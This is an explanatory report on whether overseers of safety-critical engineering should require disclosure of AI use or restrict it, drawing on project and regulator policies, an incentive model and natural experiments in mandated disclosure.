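# Disclosure mandates versus use restrictions for AI in safety-critical engineering

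## What is being compared: telling overseers about AI use, and limiting it

Safety-critical engineering is the design, building and checking of systems whose failure can kill or injure people, such as flight controls, car brakes, railway signals and medical devices. Engineers now use AI to write software, derive written requirements from existing code, generate tests and look for faults, and auditors use it to read evidence. Anyone with authority over the work can require people to disclose their AI use, or can limit or ban it. Disclosure alone doesn't change the work, and a limit or ban achieves little if nobody can tell when someone breaks it.

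### AI in the product and AI at the engineer's desk

AI can run inside a finished product, as when a neural network detects pedestrians for a car's braking system. An engineer can also use AI to make or check a product that contains no AI, only ordinary code that a model wrote. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both situations, along with conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment.

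Much official guidance deals with AI inside the product. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software handbook, advises keeping AI to non-safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented argument for its safety. Most of the topic concerns training data, drift and monitoring, which matter for a model in service but much less for one used only to write code or tests before the product shipped. The main concerns then are whether the code or tests are correct and whether a competent person has checked them.

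For both disclosure mandates and use restrictions, "AI use" here means using an AI system to produce or check an engineering or audit work product. Checking belongs in the definition. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant deployed on live C and C++ projects at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. Developers used its verification tool more than any other, and they ran it on their own existing code as well as on code the assistant had generated. A rule that covered only AI-generated code would miss much of this use.

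### Disclosure mandate, use restriction, conditional permission

A disclosure mandate requires people to state whether or how they used AI, without forbidding the use. For example, the California Department of General Services' *Solicitations* (2025) sets out a clause that every written state solicitation must include. The clause requires bidders to notify the State in writing if they intend to use generative AI on any part of a deliverable that materially affects a State system, risk to the State or performance of the contract. Bidders who fail to report this may lose the bid. The clause does not ban any use of AI, although after the notice the State may add special contract terms or reject a bid that presents an unacceptable risk.

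PX4, an open-source flight-control system for drones, applies the same idea to safety-critical code. PX4's *AI Coding Assistants* states, "Using AI tools is optional. Disclosing their use is not." Every commit (a recorded change to the code) with AI-assisted content must include a line naming the tool and the model. Compilers, formatters and classic autocomplete are exempt. PX4 tells contributors that its reviewers cannot reliably detect AI use and will not try. By the project's own account, then, the detection probability (the chance that a false statement or a forbidden use comes to light) is low. If undisclosed use is discovered, it is grounds for reverting the change.

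A use restriction forbids AI use altogether or for named tasks. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* collected the AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that some ban AI outright. NLnet Labs, which writes software for the internet's naming system, accepts only human-written code and documentation, with no language model output. DuckDB, a database project, forbids contributors from using AI for their comments to maintainers.

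A restriction can also depend on the stakes of the task. The draft Annex 22 to the European Union's manufacturing rules for medicines covers AI models in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, also published the draft. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a June 2026 news item, the draft stated that generative AI should not be used in critical applications, and the European Medicines Agency is now reassessing this. In software, under the developer manual of QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, maintainers were to decline any contribution they believed to derive from AI. A May 2026 patch, *docs/devel*, proposed relaxing this rule.

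A conditional permission allows AI use only if people carry out stated checks on the output. The *AI Policy* of RIOT, an operating system for small embedded devices, lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read and review all code and text generated by a language model before asking anyone else to look at it. Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, for self-driving software, takes the same approach and explicitly states that it is not a ban. Its rationale is that AI reduces the effort of producing a change but not of understanding or reviewing it, so a contributor who skips verification shifts that effort to the reviewers.

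The checks can be specific. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. An assistant that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any non-trivial one, write a fix, test it and state what it could not test. Aviation-style certification has reached a similar position. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software firm Wind River, said in the talk *AI-Based Tooling* that an AI tool cannot earn credit towards certification without a human in the loop until the standard for qualifying tools changes.

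Real rules often mix these elements. PX4 requires contributors to disclose AI use and to understand every line they submit. The *Contribution Guidelines* for Zephyr, another embedded operating system, likewise combine disclosure with human review. If faults became rarer after PX4 adopted its rule, it would be hard to tell whether disclosure or the duty to understand the code was responsible. Permission to use AI can also act as a restriction, because few people will use it if the required checks take longer than writing the code by hand.

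### Who could tell whom

An overseer is anyone with authority to examine the work and act on the findings. Safety-critical engineering usually has several, in a chain that runs from the worker to the firm, an independent assessor, and then a regulator.

Only the worker can say what instructions the AI system received, how much of its draft survived and how carefully anyone read it. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors for much of this information, including the tools, the prompts or a summary of them, the portions affected and the testing. Inside an organisation, the worker is more likely to tell a manager first. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interim notice *Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024) required FAA employees who wanted to use generative AI to discuss it with their immediate supervisor.

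The firm knows what its workers report and what its systems log, and it can pass this on to a client, an assessor or a regulator. California's clause covers disclosure from supplier to client. Disclosure from firm to regulator has an established model outside AI. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* explains that a US statute obliges the agency to require safety critical information from companies that apply for approval of an airliner design. An AI disclosure mandate could use the same channel, though Congress wrote the duty for other purposes.

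The independent assessor, a person or company outside the project who examines the evidence, could tell the regulator what the firm disclosed and whether the evidence supported it. Assessors and regulators may also use AI, and they could owe the firms they judge a disclosure. Under its policy, the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent body, limits staff to authorised AI and automatically destroys generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days (DOT, 2026). A firm that asked a month later how an official had used AI might find little to examine.

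Information about AI use can be lost at any link in the chain between contributor and overseer. In July 2026 Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, circulated a change to the line that marks AI-assisted patches. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer was removing these lines before applying patches. The contributor had disclosed the AI use honestly, but people further along the chain would not have seen the disclosure. An overseer at the end of the chain needs a verifiable disclosure, a statement that the overseer can test against evidence its author does not fully control.

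### Integrity levels and safety cases

Safety standards assign code an integrity level based on how bad a failure would be, and that level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Industrial control systems have safety integrity levels (SIL), cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and aircraft software has design assurance levels (DAL). The same coding agent might write routines for a car's seat heater and its brakes, but the brake routine would require much more evidence. Rules on AI use can follow these levels too, requiring only disclosure at the lowest and banning AI use at the highest.

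The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a related grade, the Documentation Level, to set the minimum information about software that a device maker should submit. Infusion pumps are generally at the Enhanced level, according to a note now at the top of FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014).

FDA also recommends that pump makers present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the device deals adequately with its hazards. In FDA's description, a safety case has claims (statements about a property of the system), evidence (test data, analysis, expert opinion) and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. A claim about the whole pump rests on narrower claims about its parts, down to individual tests. The argument should also address how much confidence the evidence deserves. The guidance predates coding agents and has no question about them, but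 a pump maker would naturally discuss AI use when addressing that confidence.

### An infusion pump with an AI-drafted safety check

An infusion pump delivers fluid, often a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. Suppose a nurse programs the drug, its concentration and the rate. Before delivery starts, the pump's software compares the resulting dose with limits in a stored drug library, and it blocks the infusion or warns the nurse if the dose is outside them. This check should catch mundane mistakes that FDA lists, such as accidentally pressing a key twice or entering the wrong concentration. The software can also fail, for example because of an uninitialised variable or because someone loaded the wrong drug library. Software error messages were among the problems FDA saw most often in reports on pumps, and it concluded that better verification and validation of designs might have prevented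 many injuries.

A hypothetical firm is updating this dose-limit check. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps, drafts the new function and its tests. One engineer reviews the draft, sees the tests pass and approves it. The firm then submits the pump to FDA through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

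Suppose also that the draft has a flaw that makes the function treat a drug with no library entry as having no limit, so it allows any dose. The agent's tests never try a missing entry. The safety case includes the claim that the pump blocks doses above the limit, supported by passed tests and a review record. Because one system wrote both the code and the tests, the tests give the code less independent support than they appear to, but an FDA reviewer has no way to see this.

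Under a disclosure mandate, the firm's submission would have to report the agent's part in the work. The firm could comply by saying only that it used AI tools in software development, which would help nobody. It could also state that the agent wrote the function and its tests, and describe what the engineer checked. Neither statement would remove the flaw. The patient would benefit only if the duty to disclose made the engineer read the code more carefully, or if someone at FDA responded by asking for more tests. The firm also relies on its engineer to report the agent's role, so it would need its own disclosure rule or logs.

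Under a use restriction, the engineer would write the check by hand. A person can forget the same entry, so the gain depends on how human and AI error rates compare on this kind of task. The firm would have to decide, for example, whether autocomplete counts and whether an engineer may ask a model to look for faults in handwritten code. It would also have to police its own staff. FDA would receive the same submission whether the firm obeyed the rule or secretly broke it.

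Under a conditional permission, the agent's draft could stay if the engineer performed the required checks. Reading every line might miss the flaw, and having a person write tests from the requirement, without seeing the agent's code, would be more likely to expose it. The firm would need to keep records of these checks for an inspector to review. But the inspector would not know which functions the condition covered unless the firm also disclosed its AI use, or applied the same checks to all code at that integrity level. A conditional permission therefore tends to need some disclosure to work in practice.

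### What a disclosure is for

Overseers may want to know about AI use for three different reasons, and the reasons call for different kinds of evidence.

Sometimes disclosure informs a choice. California wants to know about generative AI before it signs a contract, while it can still change the terms or pick another bidder. A hospital comparing two infusion pumps might want to know for the same reason. This kind of disclosure works only if the recipient has alternatives and can judge what the statement implies about quality. It does not require the firm to do anything differently.

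Disclosure may also make the person disclosing more careful. Contributors to PX4 certify that they have personally reviewed what they submit, and the project does not accept "the AI wrote it" as an answer in review. The pump engineer might check the missing-entry case more closely if a signed statement about the agent were going to FDA. This could work even if nobody at FDA read the statement, as long as the engineer thought someone might. Disclosure could also make the engineer less careful, if the engineer felt it had passed responsibility to the reader.

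Finally, disclosing AI use may help overseers decide where to spend their limited inspection time. Under the Linux kernel guidelines, a maintainer may ask for extra testing or review a patch with extra scrutiny, and contributors should expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of the patch. Disclosure helps inspection this way only if AI use is a fair guide to where the faults are and the overseer has the time and skill to follow up.

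The purpose also determines what a useful statement contains. The patch Corbet circulated replaced the names of the tool and model with the label "LLM", on the ground that the names gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, suggested recording what the model had done, such as design, code generation or tests. For the pump, a note that an agent wrote both the code and the tests would lead a reviewer to the weak spot, but the product name would not. The model version might still matter later if a pattern of faults emerged in one version and FDA wanted to find every device it had been used on.

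A finding about one purpose of disclosure may not apply to another. Evidence that buyers avoid products with an AI label does not show that an inspector who reads the label will find the missing library entry, and an experiment in which authors take more care is not evidence about readers. The purposes can also conflict. The kernel guidelines allow a maintainer to give an AI-assisted patch extra testing or to reject it outright. Contributors who expect rejection have a reason not to disclose AI use, and if they stay silent, maintainers lose information about where to look.

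## What theory predicts about disclosure and bans

According to a well-known argument in economics, disclosure mandates should be unnecessary. If people can prove what they know at no cost, those with good news will volunteer it, and readers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. The argument's conditions mostly fail for AI use, and how they fail shows what a mandate or a ban would have to achieve.

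### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, but buyers know only that it holds between zero and 100. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Sellers foresee this and state the true number. Economists call this process unraveling. The seller with 100 apples discloses first, then the seller with 99, who is now the best of those still silent, and so on down.

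Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which of several pieces of data to show. His account also covers a firm trying to persuade its regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding something, the regulator assumes that the missing item is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

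Suppose every infusion pump maker could prove how thoroughly its engineers had checked AI-drafted code. A maker whose staff wrote independent tests would tell FDA. A maker whose engineer had only read the code would disclose that too, because FDA would otherwise assume it had checked nothing. FDA would need no mandate as long as it assumed the worst of makers that stayed silent. Grossman concluded that buyers do better without a broad disclosure law when proof is free, because sellers who fear lawsuits disclose so much under such a law that buyers struggle to interpret it. But he also warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and he urged extreme caution about the policy conclusion.

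### Why the argument breaks down for AI use

An engineer who wrote the pump's dose check by hand has no easy way to prove it. If overseers regard work done without AI as the best kind, unraveling should start with the firms that used none, but it never does because a dishonest firm can make the same statement. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) suggests that a claim of no AI use may even arouse suspicion where people think AI use is widespread and helpful. Claims about review are also hard to verify. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "Our engineer reviewed the code carefully" is closer to the doctor's claim.

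Readers may also miss what a firm leaves out. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can absorb only some of the data, the seller can report the most favourable items. *Disclosure*, a review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), describes how studios withhold films from critics before release when they expect bad reviews. These films at first do better than films that critics saw early and mostly disliked. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Overseers are trained to be more sceptical than cinema audiences, but they get little feedback here, since an FDA reviewer seldom learns which of the submissions that don't mention AI contained AI-written code.

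Finally, overseers disagree about whether AI use is desirable, whereas everyone prefers more apples. One assessor might distrust tests because a model wrote them, while another might welcome the extra cases they cover. People also disagree about what counts as AI use. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure in research papers, were unsure which uses to report, and several asked for guidance. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance work, 16 workers (39%) said they would disclose AI use only if a client asked, while about a quarter of clients expected workers to volunteer it. Where workers behave this way, not disclosing AI use mostly means that no client asked about it.

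Not disclosing can be a poor indicator of quality, even when quality is easy to prove and everyone agrees on what is good. Starting in 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades, according to an essay in The Regulatory Review. 57.6% of inspections led to an online grade, and 48% of the restaurants that declined had earned an A.

Grossman did see a use for disclosure laws when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. Overseers of AI-assisted engineering are often in that position. Without a disclosure rule, an FDA reviewer would have to think to ask whether the same AI agent wrote both a dose check and its tests.

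### A model of hiding, disclosing and abstaining

A disclosure mandate attaches a penalty to silence about AI use. A ban attaches the penalty to the use itself. To compare them, suppose that a firm gains b from using AI on a task, mostly by saving time. If it discloses the use, it pays d in extra review, delay and stigma. If it hides the use and the overseer finds out, it pays F, which might be a fine or a lost approval. The overseer finds out with detection probability p. A firm that cares only about its own costs and gains compares three payoffs:

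- no AI use: 0
- AI use, disclosed: b − d
- AI use, hidden: b − pF

Under a ban, the firm can't disclose without admitting the offence, so it chooses between using AI secretly and not using it. The ban deters it when pF is at least b. Under a mandate, the firm discloses when d is no greater than pF, so that disclosing is no worse than hiding, and no greater than b, so that disclosing is no worse than giving up AI. The gain b doesn't affect the choice between hiding and disclosing, because the firm keeps it either way. The expected penalty therefore only has to match the cost of disclosure, whereas under a ban it has to match the firm's whole gain from AI.

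Suppose a firm gains b = 100 from using AI, pays d = 20 to disclose it, and faces a penalty of F = 1,000 if caught hiding it. The mandate works if the overseer catches at least 2% of hidden use, while the ban requires at least 10%. At a detection probability of 5%, the expected penalty for hiding is 50. That is more than the cost of disclosure, so the firm discloses under a mandate, but less than the gain from AI, so under a ban it uses AI and hides it.

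If d rises to 150, disclosing leaves the firm 50 worse off than if it had never used AI, so it won't disclose at any detection probability. It hides its AI use when that probability is below 10% and stops using AI at 10% or above. The mandate then acts as a ban, even though it doesn't prohibit AI use.

| Rule | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, d = 20 | hides | discloses | discloses |
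| Mandate, d = 60 | hides | hides | discloses |
| Mandate, d = 150 | hides | hides | no AI use |
| Ban | hides | hides | no AI use |

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists similar factors for writers, including the chance that readers recognise AI's contribution, the penalty for a false claim and the expected stigma. It also lists possible benefits of disclosure, such as appearing honest, which would reduce d.

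Overseers control part of d, the penalty for disclosing AI use, for example when a kernel maintainer rejects a patch because of its AI label. Colleagues and clients control another part. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when others could see that they used it, and they performed somewhat worse. In the formal model of research papers in *AI and the research assistant* (2026), the extra stigma of disclosing shrinks as readers grow more confident that silent authors used AI too. The same model predicts that larger teams disclose more because coauthors share the stigma, but in the raw data solo authors disclosed most often. Such models are useful for reasoning about incentives but unreliable for forecasting disclosure rates.

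The penalty matters as much as detection. If a software project only reverts an undisclosed AI-assisted change, the contributor loses roughly the gain from making it, so F is about 100 instead of 1,000. The mandate would then need a detection probability of 20%, and a ban would need 100%. Better records can help with detection. For peer reviewers, *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) proposes sending permitted AI use through a trusted log. Honest users could then easily back up their statements, and overseers would have fewer unexplained cases to investigate.

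Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, analysed a richer version of the same choice for content platforms such as YouTube. In their model, some creators' audiences mark down work labelled as AI-made more than others do. When AI content is moderately good, creators with the most hostile audiences avoid AI, those with tolerant audiences use it and disclose it, and those in between use it and hide it. A disclosure mandate maximises the platform's profit only when both the quality of AI content and the cost saving from using AI are moderate. When AI content is very good, the platform does best with no penalty for hiding it.

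A safety regulator should not copy that last result, because the platform in Wu and colleagues' model loses money when viewers shun good content, and the model leaves out injuries to patients. But their analysis does correct the simpler model. In the simpler model, if AI improves until b is 300, a ban needs a detection probability of 30%, while the mandate still needs only 2%, provided that d stays at 20. In Wu and colleagues' model, the cost of an AI label grows with the value of the content, so hiding can spread as AI gets better. A mandate therefore keeps its advantage over a ban only if overseers stop d from rising along with b.

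### Getting information into routine decisions

Even a truthful disclosure achieves little if nobody acts on it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examines rules that require organisations to publish standardised facts for a regulatory purpose, an approach now known as targeted transparency. It describes an "action cycle" in which the organisation produces the information, users notice it and change their choices, and the organisation notices those changes and improves what it does. The cycle can break at any step.

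Their main condition for success is that information becomes part of the routine decisions of both users and the disclosing organisation. Users have to receive it when and where they already make choices, in a form they can use, and the organisation has to consider their reactions in its own management decisions. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet the condition for users well, because diners see a letter in the window before they walk in. Disclosure of medical errors does badly because patients often can't choose their hospital and experts struggle to separate errors from unavoidable harm. Few people are also present when an error happens, and the same is true of AI use.

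Fung and colleagues also distinguish between a disclosure policy having effects and achieving its aims. After the US government required factories to report toxic releases, total releases fell, but some manufacturers may have switched to more toxic chemicals that were not on the list. Companies could respond similarly to an AI disclosure mandate. Amazon's self-publishing service, for example, requires authors to disclose AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content. Under a rule like that, a pump maker could have an engineer lightly edit each draft and call the code AI-assisted.

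Most of these systems inform the public, whereas an AI-use disclosure would usually go to one overseer with the power to act. This shortens the cycle, because FDA doesn't have to wait for hospitals to switch pumps. The disclosure still has to fit the reviewer's routine, though. If an agent wrote both the code and the tests, the reviewer has to learn this before deciding what to ask, and the procedure needs a step where the reviewer can act on it, such as by requesting independent tests. The firm's managers also need to know about that step when they plan the work, so that they have a reason to commission the independent tests from the start.

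Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found related weaknesses in laws that require AI developers to describe their training data. The required descriptions often don't match the law's goals, are hard to check, and may not change what developers do. An AI-use rule that required only the tool's name would have the same mismatch with its goals.

### Does mandated disclosure fail?

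In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosures* (2017), a translation of their 2011 article, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the method. Their examples include loan terms, surgical risks and the warnings police give suspects. In each, someone with more expertise gives standard information to a person facing an unfamiliar choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that lawmakers misunderstand how people make such decisions, and that disclosure depends on too many unlikely things going right, from the drafting of the rule to the reader's final choice. They add that it can harm the people it is meant to help and crowd out better laws. They do not claim that information never helps anyone.

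Critics reply that this considers only how disclosure affects readers. The essay in The Regulatory Review points out that sellers sometimes improve when they have to publish, even if buyers do nothing. Kidney dialysis centres that received poor public ratings later had lower death rates, although their patient numbers did not change. The essay also treats attempts to game a rule as a sign that firms take it seriously. *Disclosure as Distribution* (2021) argues that partly successful disclosure should not be counted as a failure, and notes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that disclosure can work where some readers are sophisticated, as in securities markets.

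That concession matters for AI use in safety-critical work because the reader would normally be a certifier, assessor or inspector, who handles similar files every week and can demand more evidence. The objection about people facing a once-in-a-lifetime choice mostly doesn't apply here, but the objection about volume still does. If every submission contains the sentence "AI tools may have been used in development", the expert will soon skip it, as borrowers skip the small print.

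Loewenstein and colleagues, who favour disclosure, conclude that it often affects providers more than readers, but not always for the better. Some providers improve their conduct before anyone sees it, while others feel free to pursue their own interests once they have given a warning.

### When a restriction should win

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, recommend bans where people's varied responses to information would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, such as mercury in food. They also advise against relying on transparency where there is no agreed measure of the risk or the agency lacks the capacity to oversee it.

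Adding harm to the earlier model allows a more exact comparison between disclosure and a ban. Let h be the extra expected harm from using AI on a task instead of doing it by hand, in the same units as b. Let r be the share of that harm that extra review removes once the overseer knows about the AI use. Disclosed use is then worth b − d − (1 − r)h to society, and a ban that everyone obeys is worth zero.

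With b = 100 and d = 20, a task with h = 50 is worth doing with AI even if the review catches nothing, and a ban would lose that gain. If h is 1,000, disclosed use is worthwhile only if the review removes at least 92% of the added harm. That may be realistic for a short function that an assessor can test on every possible input. It is much harder for a hazard analysis, where the typical mistake is leaving out a hazard. The case for a restriction is therefore strongest when the harm is severe and the checking is weak.

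The restriction also has to be enforceable. Suppose h is 1,000 and the detection probability is 5%. Firms ignore the ban and use AI secretly, without extra review, for a net loss of 900. Under a mandate with the same detection probability, firms disclose their use, and if the review removes only half of the harm, the net loss is still 420. An overseer who chose the ban because the stakes were high would therefore do worse than one who chose the mandate.

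These conditions often conflict, because AI use tends to leave little trace in work that is hard to check, such as reasoning in a document. A ban is more practical when engineers work on a closed network with no access to a model, or when a firm already logs every tool used on the code. The sign of h is also uncertain, because a model may make fewer dangerous mistakes than an engineer on some tasks. Overseers would need to measure this again as models change.

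### Regulating the technology, the result or the management process

Choosing between disclosure and a ban is part of a wider question about what an overseer should control. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, distinguishes rules that prescribe the technology a firm uses, set the result it must achieve, or require it to plan and manage its own risks. Prescribing technology suits industries where firms are alike and the overseer knows what works. Setting results suits cases where the overseer can measure them. Management rules are useful where neither approach fits, as in food processing, where firms must identify and control their own hazards.

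An AI ban regulates the technology, so the overseer must know that the tool is worse than the alternative across many firms and tasks. That is hard to know when firms use different models for different jobs. A rule about results would require only that the pump never exceeds a drug's limit, however the firm wrote the dose check. This would be ideal if anyone could measure it in advance, but a missing library entry might go unnoticed for years before it hurt a patient. Grossman's remedy for quality that buyers can't verify was a warranty against breakdown. A warranty also depends on the result, and a payment after a death is a poor substitute for preventing it.

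A management rule would require the pump maker to decide where AI is acceptable, who checks its output and what records to keep, and then to follow that plan. Conditional permission is close to this, and disclosure can be one of the records that an inspector asks for. But a firm can write a good plan and ignore it. An inspector who reads only the plan will not notice, so the overseer still needs a real chance of detecting this.

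## Natural experiments: when published disclosure changed what firms did

For decades, regulators have required firms to publish safety information. Some of these rules covered only part of an industry, so researchers could compare the covered firms with similar firms outside the rule. This is a natural experiment because the researchers did not assign firms to the groups. Its weak point is the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.

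### Drinking-water reports

A 1996 US law made community water suppliers send customers an annual report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers serving up to 500 people only had to provide the report on request, while those serving 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Suppliers serving 10,000 or more had to mail it, and those serving at least 100,000 also had to put it online.

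Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared suppliers that had to mail their reports with smaller ones that did not, before and after the rule. Mailing reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead report that the larger suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years before 1998, and that their more serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%. This result could be biased because large suppliers have more money and staff than small ones and might have improved faster anyway.

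Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the exercise for the whole country, using data on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier that had to publish its report with a similar one below the 500-customer line, based on region, ownership, water source and past violations. After 1998, health-related violations per supplier fell by 0.023 a year above the line and rose by about 0.016 below it. If the suppliers above the line would otherwise have seen the same rise, the rule reduced their violations by 0.039, or about a third of their usual rate. This method is called difference-in-differences. As a check, they reran the analysis as if the rule had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, and found no significant effect in any of these tests.

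Mailing had seemed to drive the result in Massachusetts, but in the matched national comparison it made no measurable difference, while online posting did. A model that pooled all the suppliers gave the opposite result. Baker and colleagues concluded that whether suppliers disclosed mattered more than how. But when they excluded suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and controlled for size more flexibly, they no longer found an effect, so larger suppliers may account for much of the improvement.

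A more serious problem is that suppliers monitor their own water, so a violation appears in the data only if a sample catches it. Earlier research had found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid recording violations. Checking for this nationally would have meant reading paper records for more than 46,000 suppliers, so nobody knows how much of the fall in recorded violations came from cleaner water and how much from strategic sampling.

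It is also unclear why a water supplier would respond. Its customers can't switch to a competitor, and they drink only a tiny share of the water they buy. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected political pressure. They thought suppliers were unlikely to have learned anything from compiling the reports, since they already had to report the same violations to the state. Baker and colleagues later found that the effect lasted through 2001, with no consistent sign that it varied with customers' income, race, education or voting. They came to favour learning and better processes as the explanation, though they could not test it directly. Under either explanation, violations fell further once customers received data that a regulator had held for years.

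### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Mining offers a purer test of whether the audience matters, because the safety information was already public. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, made mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) include their safety records in their financial reports. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the rules called for violation figures for each mine and the total number of penalties, including any the company was contesting.

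Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. Their early conference summary reported that citations (violations that inspectors write up) and injuries both fell by about 11%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* cites a version of the study covering 151 SEC-registered owners, which found about 11% fewer citations per inspection hour and 13% fewer injuries. Productivity also fell, which suggests that owners spent working time on safety rather than just tidying up their records.

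Investors seem to have noticed the new information. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, reports that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards.

The main threat to the estimate is that companies registered with the SEC differ from private mine owners, so it would also pick up anything else that affected the registered companies at the time, such as closer press attention. Citations also depend on inspectors, who may have treated these companies differently once investors would see the citations. The fall in injuries is some evidence against this, although mines report their own injuries.

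### Press releases about workplace violations

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to publicise serious violations. According to the *Safety+Health* magazine article *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), OSHA required a press release for any fine of at least $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff because workplaces fined just above it should be much like those fined just below it, except that OSHA publicised only the fines above it.

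Johnson found that publicising one facility's violations led other facilities to comply substantially better and to have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

The method would fail if inspectors or employers could choose which side of the cutoff a fine fell on, for instance by settling on $39,000 to keep a firm out of the news. The evidence also comes from fines near the cutoff, so it reveals little about publicity for minor violations. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective.

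OSHA, not the firms, disclosed the violations, which its own inspectors had found. In the model of hiding and disclosing AI use, this kind of publicity would raise F, the penalty for a firm that the overseer catches. A medical device regulator could therefore support an AI disclosure mandate by publicising cases of hidden AI use, though it would first have to find them.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

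For years the best-known success of mandated disclosure was Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grade cards. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors score each restaurant out of 100, and a score of 90 or more earns an A. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, and until a city adopted it, restaurants there could choose whether to show the card.

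In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared restaurants before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced, and across cities that adopted the rule at different dates. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. They also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California and to admissions for other digestive disorders.

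The reported fall in illness was the most influential finding. Fung and Weil's work on targeted transparency treated the Los Angeles cards as a model. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that adopted grading after the original study came out, and found that people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. Nobody had re-examined the finding in nearly 15 years.

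Ho and colleagues revisited the evidence on Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards while planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26, covering 1983 to 2009, and collected records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. The longer series showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994. Investigators traced it mainly to one egg ranch. Illness then fell steeply across the region. In 1998, the year the cards appeared, reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grading. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, so they included the decline but not the peak.

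As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues ran the original model on the rest of Southern California as if that region had introduced grading. The estimated effects were as large as those for Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the model. It was meant to compare four separate trends, for food-related and other digestive admissions in Los Angeles and in a comparison area, but it used a single trend for both kinds of admission in the comparison area. In Southern California, food-related admissions fell while other digestive admissions rose, so the average fitted neither. The calculation below shows the effect when Southern California is the comparison area. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions, where −0.28 means a fall of about a quarter, and the last row is slightly inexact because of rounding.

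| | Original model | Separate trends |
|---|---|---|
| Food-related: Los Angeles minus comparison area | −0.20 − (−0.05) = −0.15 | −0.19 − (−0.19) = 0.00 |
| Other digestive: Los Angeles minus comparison area | 0.09 − (−0.05) = 0.14 | 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01 |
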